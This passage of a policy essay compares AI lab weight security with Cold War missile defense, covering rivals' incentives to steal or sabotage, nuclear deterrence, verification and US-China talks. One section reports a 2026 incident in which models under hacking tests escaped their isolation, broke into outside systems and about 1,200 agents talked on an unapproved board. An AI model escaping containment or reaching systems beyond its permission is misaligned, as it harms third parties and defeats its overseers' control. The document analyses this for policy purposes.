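A lab at SL4 might shut out every country except the two or three able to mount a top-priority operation. A country that lost access would then fall behind both the leader and the countries that still had access. It might try to steal the model from a country that had already stolen it, since that copy could be easier to reach than the original.

The countries that could still get in would have reason to distrust one another too. If two of them relied on the same flaw and one got caught, the lab would fix it and both would lose access. So each might want to use the flaw before the other got caught, or might tip off the lab once it had its own copy of the weights.

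This is conjecture, and there are reasons to think the effect would be small. A country without large data centers has little use for stolen weights, and it can download open-weight models instead. If fewer countries hold a dangerous model, it can also leak from fewer places.

### Acting before the lab is secure

A visible move toward SL5 gives a rival a reason to steal model weights before the new protections are in place. Suppose an intelligence agency has one good way into a lab and will probably lose it after using it once. This year's model is worth 1 to the agency and next year's will be worth 3. If the method has a 60 percent chance of working in either year, stealing now is worth 0.6 and waiting is worth 1.8, so the agency should wait. But if the lab will have cut that chance to 10 percent by next year, waiting is worth only 0.3, and the agency should steal now.

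The deadline matters only if the agency has been holding back. If it can copy weights repeatedly without getting caught, it is probably doing so already. But it may also use the remaining time to recruit employees or hide software in the lab's systems, hoping they will still be there after the lab tightens its security.

The temptation to sabotage could be stronger. Thiergart argues that the incentive will rise steeply as AI begins to do much of AI research, because a lab that loses even a few weeks then might never catch up. Thiergart sees this as a reason to reach SL5 quickly. But a rival might decide to attack before the lab reaches SL5, because that level of security would also shut out the rival's hackers.

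Anthropic has said publicly that it thinks its AI systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and that it aims to finish the broad hardening of its systems by July. It expects to have met most of its hardening goals by the time the acceleration comes, but a rival that took the dates literally would see several months in which the lab was becoming much more valuable and could still be broken into.

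Tighter security can also reveal what a lab has built. Anthropic's original safety policy required stronger protection against theft once a model passed certain levels of ability. Under such a rule, a rival that saw a lab add guards and restrictions could infer that a model had passed one of those levels, even if the lab had announced nothing.

A rival is less likely to rush to act because the July 2027 goals fall well short of SL5 and labs miss deadlines. Anthropic, for example, moved the target for its isolated-network prototype from May to September 2026 because it wanted the staff for other security work. A rival that expects theft to become a little harder each year has less reason to hurry than one that expects to lose access on a known date. Much of the security work is also hidden from outsiders, although a country with spies in the lab would see it, and that country is best placed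 to act.

In the missile cases, nobody attacked a shield to prevent its completion. An attack on SDI or THAAD could have started a war with the United States. Copying model weights is much less dangerous, so a government that would never bomb a radar might still steal them sooner, before security improves. Physical sabotage of an American data center carries a greater risk of war than theft does, and a rival would need a much stronger reason to attempt it.

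### After the leader has acted

A state leading in AI could cripple its rival's spying and then rely on its own security to stop what was left, much as a country with missile defense might strike first and face only a weakened retaliation. It might expel intelligence officers, arrest the rival's recruits inside its labs and break into the computers of the rival's hacking units. This might, for example, cut the number of independent attempts to steal its model weights from 50 to 5.

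| Attempts the lab stops | Chance of at least one theft in 50 attempts | Chance of at least one theft in 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | Almost 100 percent | 67 percent |
| 95 percent | 92 percent | 23 percent |
| 99 percent | 39 percent | 5 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 5 percent | 0.5 percent |

In theory, partial security follows the same pattern as missile defense. It works better after the leader has acted, and the lab that stops 95 percent of attacks gains the most.

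In practice, the leader would struggle to limit the number of attempts. Hackers who lose their tools can write new ones, whereas a country needs years to replace missiles destroyed in their silos. RAND cites testimony by the FBI's director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and says that once a state has built up its capabilities, each further operation costs it little.

Unlike a surviving missile, a stolen model is also a poor way to retaliate. If the leader had already used a much better AI to disarm its rival, a stolen copy that took another month to get running would come too late. Weight security therefore matters most before the leader acts, while a rival could still use a stolen copy to keep up.

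Sabotage fits the missile defense precedent better. One cyberattack might delay a project by weeks and several might delay it by months, so the damage adds up as it does with warheads. If the leader had already disabled most of its rival's hackers, modest defenses might cope with the rest, but the rival could still hit the data centers with missiles.

### The danger of weak protection

Many security specialists would say this concern is misplaced, because weak protection is itself destabilizing. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the security researcher Justin Cappos says that safeguards on a model anyone can download are "effectively meaningless". The same would be true of a stolen model. A thief may also guard its copy badly, so a model that China stole for its own research could end up with a criminal group that neither government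 can deter.

An agency that steals a model worth billions of dollars will also find it easy to get funding for the next attempt. Partial measures can even make theft more tempting. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company expects stealing weights to become more attractive as Anthropic makes distillation harder and checks its customers more carefully.

The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues recognized that a lab that cannot keep a major state out has to rely on its government to deter that state. But deterring theft means threatening to punish it, and the government might have to carry out the threat without being sure who broke in. Better security would make that situation less common.

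The case against weak protection has firmer evidence. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. Thiergart describes a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. By contrast, no government is publicly known to have rushed to steal from or sabotage a lab because it was about to become secure. This is only weakly reassuring, because such an operation would be secret and no lab has come close to SL5.

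At the lower levels the two concerns hardly conflict. Bringing every frontier lab up to a solid SL3 would keep dangerous models from criminals and take little away from a major power. The conflict begins around SL4 and is sharpest on the way to SL5, when a rival could lose its access just as AI may be starting to speed up research. Even then, weak security would leave the leader at risk, because the rival could use its access to corrupt the leader's models as well as copy them.

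Brundage proposes a more limited goal: making a model cost more to steal than to rebuild. He would put most of the effort into protecting the weights and accept that many research ideas will leak, since a person can memorize an idea and pass it on in a sentence or two. In a later report that extends its security levels to such ideas, RAND agrees that they are harder to protect than weights, though it thinks labs can do a good deal. Under Brundage's approach, a rival would lose access to the finished model but keep learning how to make its own. That should worry the rival less than being shut out completely, provided it has the chips to use what it learns.

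## Where does the comparison with missile defense fail?

A country that can no longer steal an American AI model is no easier to attack than it was before. A missile shield threatens a rival's ability to retaliate, whereas lab security makes it harder for a rival to catch up in AI. If every American lab made its weights impossible to steal tomorrow, China would still have all its missiles and could still answer an attack by destroying American cities.

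### What a second strike still protects

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon considers what one country could do with a large lead in AI. He thinks a state that could destroy some of an attacker's cities would remain dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones were. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the far larger American arsenal has not forced it to disarm. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. AI is unlikely to give the United States that large an economic advantage over China.

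Fearon compares a conflict between major powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side may win even if it cares less. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that is behind in AI can still outbid the leader on whatever it cares about most. Missile defense frightens a rival when it threatens to take that ability away, so this difference weakens the missile-defense argument more than any other.

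A rival whose nuclear deterrent was intact would still have something to fear. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence. Fearon accepts a limited version of the second. He thinks the first country to use AGI on the battlefield might be able to take or hold marginal territory, even against a nuclear power, so China could lose a dispute of that kind with its nuclear arsenal intact.

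*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws a darker conclusion from the contrast with nuclear weapons. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the other side, D the cost of nuclear war if it fails, and I the cost of acting. Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. With a 10 percent chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 910, but with a 90 percent chance it need only be worth about 12. The threat of retaliation makes waiting the safer choice. In the paper's model of an AGI race, the loser cannot retaliate, and waiting does nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe, so both sides rush. But the model assumes that the winner would dominate the loser in every field. A loser with a few hundred working warheads does not fit it.

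### Could AI take the second strike away?

According to a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, the country that gets AGI first will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence remains intact, but if AGI threatens deterrence, countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to strike back.

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy every weapon on the ground and at sea, cut the communications between leaders and their forces, or stop the missiles in flight. They thought AI would help with all three but probably not enough.

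Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. AI might help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. The submarine's owner could respond by jamming the sensors or playing recorded submarine noise underwater. Fearon reports a suggestion that China could keep missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, where no foreign navy could follow them.

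AI is better suited to finding missile trucks on land, because the United States probably collects more satellite images than its analysts can study. But a country doesn't need advanced AI to hide its trucks under netting or build decoys. Cutting communications might only delay retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

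An attacker could never rehearse, so all of this would have to work the first time. Suppose B has six submarines at sea and 100 trucks on the road, and A has the same chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance that no submarine survives | Chance that no submarine or truck survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 74 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 99 percent | 94 percent | 34 percent |
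| 99.9 percent | 99.4 percent | 90 percent |

One surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The table also assumes that A's failures are independent. But a single trick that fooled A's AI might save the whole fleet, and A would learn this only by attacking.

### The case that it could

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that high costs have protected deterrence more than physical limits have. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. The leader in AI could then afford thousands of satellites to find the submarines and trucks that carry nuclear missiles, and a missile shield to stop launches from any it missed.

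In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale adds that a surprise attack in peacetime would be easier than the table suggests. Russia and China normally keep their missile trucks in garrisons, so the attacker would have to search only for the few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response.

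His shield would include about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. That many could engage about 130 missiles at once and would cost $9.5 trillion over 20 years, by the Congressional Budget Office's figures for Golden Dome. At a tenth of that price, the shield would cost a little under $50 billion a year, which the United States could afford. It could not stop a full Russian attack, but it might stop a weakened, disorganized retaliation.

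Even if the leader's costs fell to a tenth, the rival could still add missiles more cheaply than the leader could add interceptors. The American Physical Society's ratio of roughly a thousand to one against orbiting interceptors would still be a hundred to one. Pimpale illustrates his argument with a larger, hundredfold fall, in which the price of an interceptor drops from $10 million to $100,000 while a missile still costs $1 million.

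Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examined, research and administration made up about half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made both free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. To reach a tenth, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of building and launching the rockets. Pimpale thinks this is possible because most of the expense of many parts is in design and testing. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

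Pimpale estimates that it would take two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into a usable first-strike capability. During that time, the rival would see the interceptors going into orbit and could send its trucks out of their garrisons. Winter-Levy was more worried about advances a rival could not see. If the United States used AI to learn more from intelligence it already collected, China might not know that its submarines had become easier to find.

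On present evidence, Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better case. Defenders have many cheap countermeasures, and the attacker has to overcome all of them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani make an exception for AI progress that creates new military advantages faster than rivals can adapt. In that case, the comparison with missile defense becomes much stronger. Pimpale suspects that leading labs have similar abilities largely because secrets leak between them, so better security could help one country build the lead he describes. But that country would have to keep its lead for years and turn it into weapons that work. A Chinese planner worried about this would have more reason to object to satellites and interceptors than to a lab's encryption.

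The belief that a rival has a dangerous capability could do some of the damage, even if the rival lacks it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that the mere impression that an adversary can locate nuclear forces might undermine deterrence. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that a state afraid of being left behind might automate more of its nuclear forces or prepare to launch on warning. American analysts expected missile defense to provoke much the same reactions.

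### Criminals, terrorists and the models themselves

Fearon worries less about great powers using AGI against each other than about individuals and small groups using it to make biological or chemical weapons. He writes that if anyone could make a deadly and highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. The United States and China could both want to prevent this, just as both superpowers came to want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that shared dangers of this kind could create conditions for rivals to cooperate. Securing model weights also protects a lab's investment, which any company would want to do.

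Labs also have to contain their own models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when the models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI used the main model only internally and was running the models with reduced safeguards.

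The evaluator METR (2026), working with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents, or AI systems acting on their own, had communicated on an unapproved message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also got into other outside systems, including one belonging to a Modal Labs customer. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop.

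Weight security alone would not have prevented this, because an agent can do damage outside a lab without taking its weights. But isolated networks, limits on outgoing data and close monitoring help against both spies and runaway agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists security and containment among the four main parts of the company's response. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked research on how AI systems might attack the computers that host them among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. They also wanted ways to prove that a model cannot send out data without permission.

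Strict security is weaker evidence of a bid for dominance because a lab may also need it to contain its own models. The threat from ordinary criminals would not justify the measures at the top of RAND's scale, such as storing weights on an isolated network, but the risk of a model breaking out of its test environment might. A rival with similar models will need similar measures.

A second purpose does not guarantee that a rival will be reassured, however. The United States had a real reason to worry about North Korean missiles, but China still objected to THAAD. Security that a lab adopts to contain its models can shut out Chinese spies just as well as security designed for that purpose. The July incident could also alarm a rival, because if 1,200 agents could do this by accident, a government might do much more with them on purpose.

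### What a rival can see and object to

The ABM Treaty protected each government's ability to destroy the other, which both acknowledged. Stealing from foreign companies is a crime, and no government acknowledges that its safety depends on it. This difference changes what a rival can say in public but does little to reduce its fears. A rival could still ask for something like the treaty's protection of the satellites used to verify compliance, such as a right to check what a lab is doing, without claiming a right to copy its models.

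AI lab security is also much harder to see than a radar. The THAAD battery's arrival in South Korea was public, and physicists could use published figures to argue about its radar's range. Satellites cannot photograph encryption or staff vetting, so a rival may never notice a new measure. There is also no host country like South Korea for the rival to punish.

But a government may discover that a lab has improved its security when its spies stop getting information, which leaves it with less evidence of what the lab is doing. The Modern War Institute contrasts this with 1949, when American and British weather aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test. Nothing similar would reveal the first superintelligence, and even in 1949 some senior American officials refused to believe the evidence. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon,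 argues that a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives could be more dangerous than AGI itself, because states would misjudge one another.

While nobody expects a breakthrough, security measures that rivals cannot see probably calm a rivalry, because few people react to them. Once a rival expects a breakthrough, the lack of information makes it easier to assume the worst.

### Companies, copies and short-lived models

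Governments build missile shields, but private AI labs make many of the decisions about how to protect their weights, so a commercial motive is more believable. A Chinese official might also doubt that Washington could direct a private lab's AGI, a possibility that Karl Mueller of RAND raises in Kreps and colleagues' collection. But when the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, it showed that the government could intervene quickly.

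Gekker and colleagues want the government to share classified intelligence with labs and pay for security that no company could justify commercially. This would make labs safer but also weaken the claim that security is just business. A rival could reasonably ask what national purpose the extra money served. Containment would be one honest answer, and staying ahead of China might be another.

A country that builds a missile shield can say it is protecting its people's lives, because a warhead that gets through destroys a city. If a thief copies an AI model, the owner still has the model and loses only exclusive use of it. Security aimed only at another major power is harder to justify as protecting lives, because much of what it protects is the owner's lead. In this respect, a rival has more reason to see securing model weights as an attempt to stay ahead than it had with missile defense.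 The owner can reply that a stolen copy might leak to terrorists or help the thief find weaknesses in the owner's networks.

Missile forces change over decades, while the best AI model may lose its place within months. This weakens the argument in one way, since a lab that secures a model protects something that will soon be out of date. Ideas also leak out of secure projects. Hatz describes research by Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies had undermined even the Manhattan Project's security. Ord expects rival teams to stay close behind a leading AI project, even one protected as well as Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb.

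The speed of AI development leaves less time to correct a mistake. Soviet engineers had years to plan their answer to SDI because they did not expect a full American defense until after 2010. Brundage writes in the same collection that decisions by AI companies already change the competitive balance within weeks or months. A government that expects this to continue may feel it has to respond before it understands what has happened. But its nuclear weapons do not become outdated that quickly, so it could wait if it trusted them.

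### The fear of falling behind for good

A rival could object to a secure lab without fearing for its missiles. Frelinger and Mueller attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to achieve AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A government could expect that advantage to come from economic growth or influence abroad, even if it was sure it could always retaliate. It would then see anything that kept it from catching up as a threat, and weight security makes it harder to catch up by stealing a model's weights.

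Mueller's own chapter describes a policy that depends on espionage. China might let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to steal the results and put the technology to better use. A preventive attack would make little sense under such a policy. If better security stopped the espionage, China would probably spend more on its own research as long as it thought it could catch up within a year or two. Sabotage would become more attractive if it thought the gap would never close. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race might become desperate, as Japan's leaders did in 1941 when they started a disastrous war because they could not accept the alternative.

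Nuclear weapons restrain the country that is behind as well as the one that is ahead. Mueller thinks the American arsenal may do much to discourage a large attack on American AI companies, but less to discourage small, deniable ones. A rival that feared falling permanently behind would therefore be more likely to try covert sabotage than missile strikes. Pimpale argues that such interference works only before the leader has trained AI systems that are good enough. The rival would have to act while it was still unclear whether the lead would last.

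## Which reassurances were tried, and could they work for AI labs?

A government that is ahead can try to persuade its rival that it will not exploit the lead. Reagan made the most generous offer of this kind. Within a week of announcing SDI in March 1983, he told reporters that a future president could give the finished defense to the Soviet Union to prove that neither country still needed its missiles. He repeated the offer to Gorbachev at Geneva in 1985 and at Reykjavik.

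Gorbachev did not believe Reagan's offer to share the shield. According to the American record of the Reykjavik talks, he said he could not take the idea seriously when the United States would not even share oil equipment, automated machine tools or dairy machinery. Reagan seems to have meant what he said, but he would leave office long before there was a shield to share, so Soviet planners had to guess what a later president would do. Walter Mondale, his opponent in the 1984 election, had attacked the plan for handing advanced American technology to the country's main adversary. American generals would also have had a good reason to hold something back, because knowing exactly how a shield works makes it easier to defeat.

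In 1985 Reagan also offered to let Soviet experts visit American laboratories to see that SDI involved no offensive weapons, if American scientists could visit Soviet laboratories in return. A later visit suggests the idea had some merit. In July 1989 Soviet officials let American scientists and members of Congress into the laser site at Sary Shagan, which the Pentagon had portrayed as a possible threat to satellites. The visitors found that the lasers were far too weak for that.

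### Confining the work to the laboratory

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev wanted to limit what the United States could do, whatever it intended, by confining tests of space-based missile defenses to the laboratory. This was a sensible limit because the other side can detect a test in orbit but not one indoors. For the same reason, American officials in 1972 had taken the ABM Treaty's ban on developing space-based systems to apply once a prototype left the laboratory for field tests. The Reagan administration adopted a looser interpretation in 1985.

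Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, argues in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that Reagan could have accepted the laboratory limit without giving up much. He thought the program had few technical accomplishments by 1986 and enough indoor work to last for years. He also saw "plenty of wiggle room" in the word "laboratory". Reagan's advisers feared that Congress would not pay for a restricted program, but in Yonas's experience, Congress tended to give laboratories more money when nuclear testing was limited. Secretary of State George Shultz had advised Reagan to offer the Soviets "the sleeves from our vest", meaning he should give up nothing of value while letting them think they had won a major concession.

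The limit was vague enough that the United States could accept it without giving up much, but the vagueness also made it less valuable to the Soviet Union, because if the Americans could decide for themselves what counted as a laboratory, Gorbachev would have had little more than another promise.

Yonas suspects that Gorbachev also wanted the limit to restrain his own arms industry, which was preparing to launch Skif-DM. Yonas admits that nobody can know, and Gorbachev did allow the launch in May 1987. At the Washington summit that December, the two governments agreed to observe the ABM Treaty while doing whatever research and testing it permitted, but they did not settle what it permitted.

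### A briefing and a smaller radar

The United States tried to reassure China by offering to explain THAAD's technical limits. In March 2016, four months before the decision to deploy the system in South Korea, the State Department's senior arms control official, Rose Gottemoeller, said she hoped to brief China on those limits. China declined, and its officials maintained that the question was strategic, not technical. Even if China had accepted, its engineers could not have tested the radar to check the American figures.

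Wu Riqiang's RSIS commentary suggested changing the equipment instead, by pairing THAAD's interceptors with Green Pine, a radar that South Korea already used for its own missile defenses. He gave Green Pine's range as 500 kilometers, a third of the 1,500 he assumed for THAAD's radar. New software could not make up that difference. Range depends on the fourth root of signal strength, so for Green Pine to detect a target at the same distance as THAAD's radar, the target would have to reflect 81 times as strongly.

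Nothing came of the proposal. Engineers would have had to make an American interceptor work with an Israeli-built radar while North Korea kept testing missiles, and Wu did not estimate how long that would take or what it would cost. The change would also have been easy to reverse. Wu described THAAD's radar as relatively small and mobile, so the United States could have flown one in during a crisis, though China might have seen it arrive.

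These are only a few cases, and none of the offers ended a dispute by itself. Promises about intent were the least successful. Gorbachev dismissed the offer to share SDI, and a Chinese scholar dismissed South Korea's promise about the radar's mode. Limits that would be visible in the equipment were more successful. The ABM Treaty restricted interceptor sites and radars, Gorbachev was willing to trade deep cuts in missiles for the laboratory limit, and the terms China settled for in 2017 included no more THAAD batteries. Those terms also covered South Korea's alliances, so China did not insist on physical limits alone. But it could expect to notice a second battery, unlike a change in the radar's software.

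### Promises and shared access

The United States could promise never to use a lead in AI to coerce China. This would take no new technology, but the promise would be hard to define, since a government with better AI might drive a harder bargain in any negotiation. A Chinese official could also doubt the promise by citing Trump, who said "Whoever wins SI wins" at a press conference in November 2026, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.) A narrower promise, such as not to break into the computers that control nuclear weapons, would be more believable because China might catch a violation.

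An offer to share the benefits of advanced AI would face the same objection Gorbachev raised. The United States does not sell China its best chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200, which he called second-tier, was the most advanced chip China could buy under license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in other countries. A Chinese official might reasonably ask why a country that restricts chip sales would share a superintelligence. Selling access to a model is an established business, but the seller can end that access at any time, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June.

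Access would be more reassuring if China held something that the United States could not easily take back. An American lab could, for example, install its model on sealed servers in China. Google already sells its Gemini models on servers that customers keep on their own premises, though those customers are not trying to extract the weights. China would worry that the servers had a hidden off switch. The lab would worry that China could break the seals and extract the weights, so only a lab with excellent weight security could consider this arrangement.

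### Inspecting a lab without seeing the weights

Arms inspectors often have to confirm a number without learning a design. Under New START, Russian and American inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape. Inspectors could count the chips in a data center in much the same way, but finding out what the chips are doing is harder.

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a lab's account of how it trained a model. During training, the chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights, a short string that would change if the weights changed but couldn't be used to reconstruct them. The lab also keeps a full record of the training. Later, inspectors choose a few stretches of that record at random, and computers that both sides trust repeat the training for those stretches. The inspectors see only whether the resulting weights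 match the fingerprints, as they should if the lab has told the truth.

If a fraction f of the stretches is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

A lab that falsified 1 percent of its record would have a 95 percent chance of getting caught if inspectors checked 300 stretches of it. If it falsified only 0.1 percent, the chance would fall to 26 percent.

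The method can check only the chips that inspectors know about, so it requires a reliable count of chips. The same calculation also gives slightly different results on different hardware, so some cheating could pass as hardware variation. A truthful record of training does not show how the finished model is used. A lab could declare a model honestly and then use it for secret AI research alongside its work for customers. Researchers have tested parts of such schemes on small models, but no government has used one to verify an agreement.

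The two sides would also have to trust the same computers. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed instruments to examine plutonium from weapons and display only whether it passed a test. The owner had to be sure the instrument leaked no secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure the owner had not rigged it. The work produced prototypes, but the governments never put them into use.

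### Does security make inspection easier?

A lab that cannot protect its weights from its own employees cannot safely admit foreign inspectors, who would have inside access and a known loyalty to someone else. Better security would let it take that risk. Suppose the lab keeps a model of 10 trillion weights on an isolated network and lets inspectors take out a single one-megabyte report each day. At one byte per weight, an inspector who filled every report with stolen weights would need about 27,000 years to remove the whole model.

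Security also makes inspections more informative. If the United States agreed to limit the number of chips running a model, China would want to know that nobody had taken a copy to run elsewhere. Proof that the model cannot send out data without permission would also help.

The counterargument is that security also shuts out spies, and inspectors are a poor substitute because they go only where their hosts allow. A rival's own sources may find what the hosts left out. In 1983 an American satellite discovered a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty. Inspectors invited to declared sites would not have found it. A government might also secure its labs first on the promise of later inspections, then see no reason to allow them. China would then have given up a source of information and received nothing in return.

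Securing model weights would not stop an inspector from remembering a lab's research methods, so labs would have to decide whether inspections were worth that risk.

Whether security helps verification depends largely on the order of the steps. It helps if the lab designs a place for inspectors into its secure network, and the two governments agree on inspectors' access, before the lab shuts out everyone else. If the lab shuts everyone out first, a rival has only the lab's promise to restore access later. Moving faster on security than on inspection may still be necessary, because criminals will try to break in before a treaty is agreed, but this reason weakens as the lab's security goes beyond what is needed to keep criminals out.

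### Chips that enforce a limit

Chips could also enforce an agreement themselves, in two ways that RAND researchers described in 2024. A chip could stop working unless it regularly received a new license, or it could limit how fast it exchanges data with chips outside a small fixed group. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips in constant communication, while a few dozen can run one for customers, so the limit on data exchange would hinder large training runs but allow most commercial use. The distinction between training and running a model is becoming less clear, though, because training by reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model on practice problems.

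Some of the components exist. Recent Nvidia chips can prove which software they are running and keep data encrypted while they process it. Nobody has shown that these protections would survive a government that could spend years working on a chip in its own laboratory. Older chips would also remain in use. If the world's computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the lock, unlocked chips would still make up an eighth of the total after three years.

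China has already shown that it would distrust a lock built into American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, after American legislators proposed making exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that there were any. An American official would have the same doubts about a lock made in China. Bessent says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tries to develop its own. A lock found only in American chips would therefore restrict less and less of China's computing power.

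### The US-China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but about simpler things. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that they had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next day, after Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that China did not adopt the term "super intelligence".

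*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a November speech in which Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Of the announced items, this comes closest to inspection, though the two countries could compare methods without either opening a lab. Neither government's public description of the agenda mentions lab security, protecting model weights or limits on hardening data centers.

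The incident channel is also far from ready. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. He thinks the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. An American lab that had lost control of its agents might have to describe the flaw they used, and would not want to show Chinese hackers how to exploit it.

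Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human being involved, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The agreement resembles a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons that Xi reached with President Joe Biden in 2024. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, and they still have to decide what counts as a major operation, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. The agreement is a promise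 about conduct, and such promises reassured nobody about missile defense. This one requires less trust, though, because both sides have their own reasons to keep it.

In the same interview, Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Cui Fan, a professor of trade at a Beijing university, told Global Times that the United States seemed to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it kept its technological advantage. He was commenting on chips and data centers and did not mention the security of American labs. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with a tariff truce still to settle.
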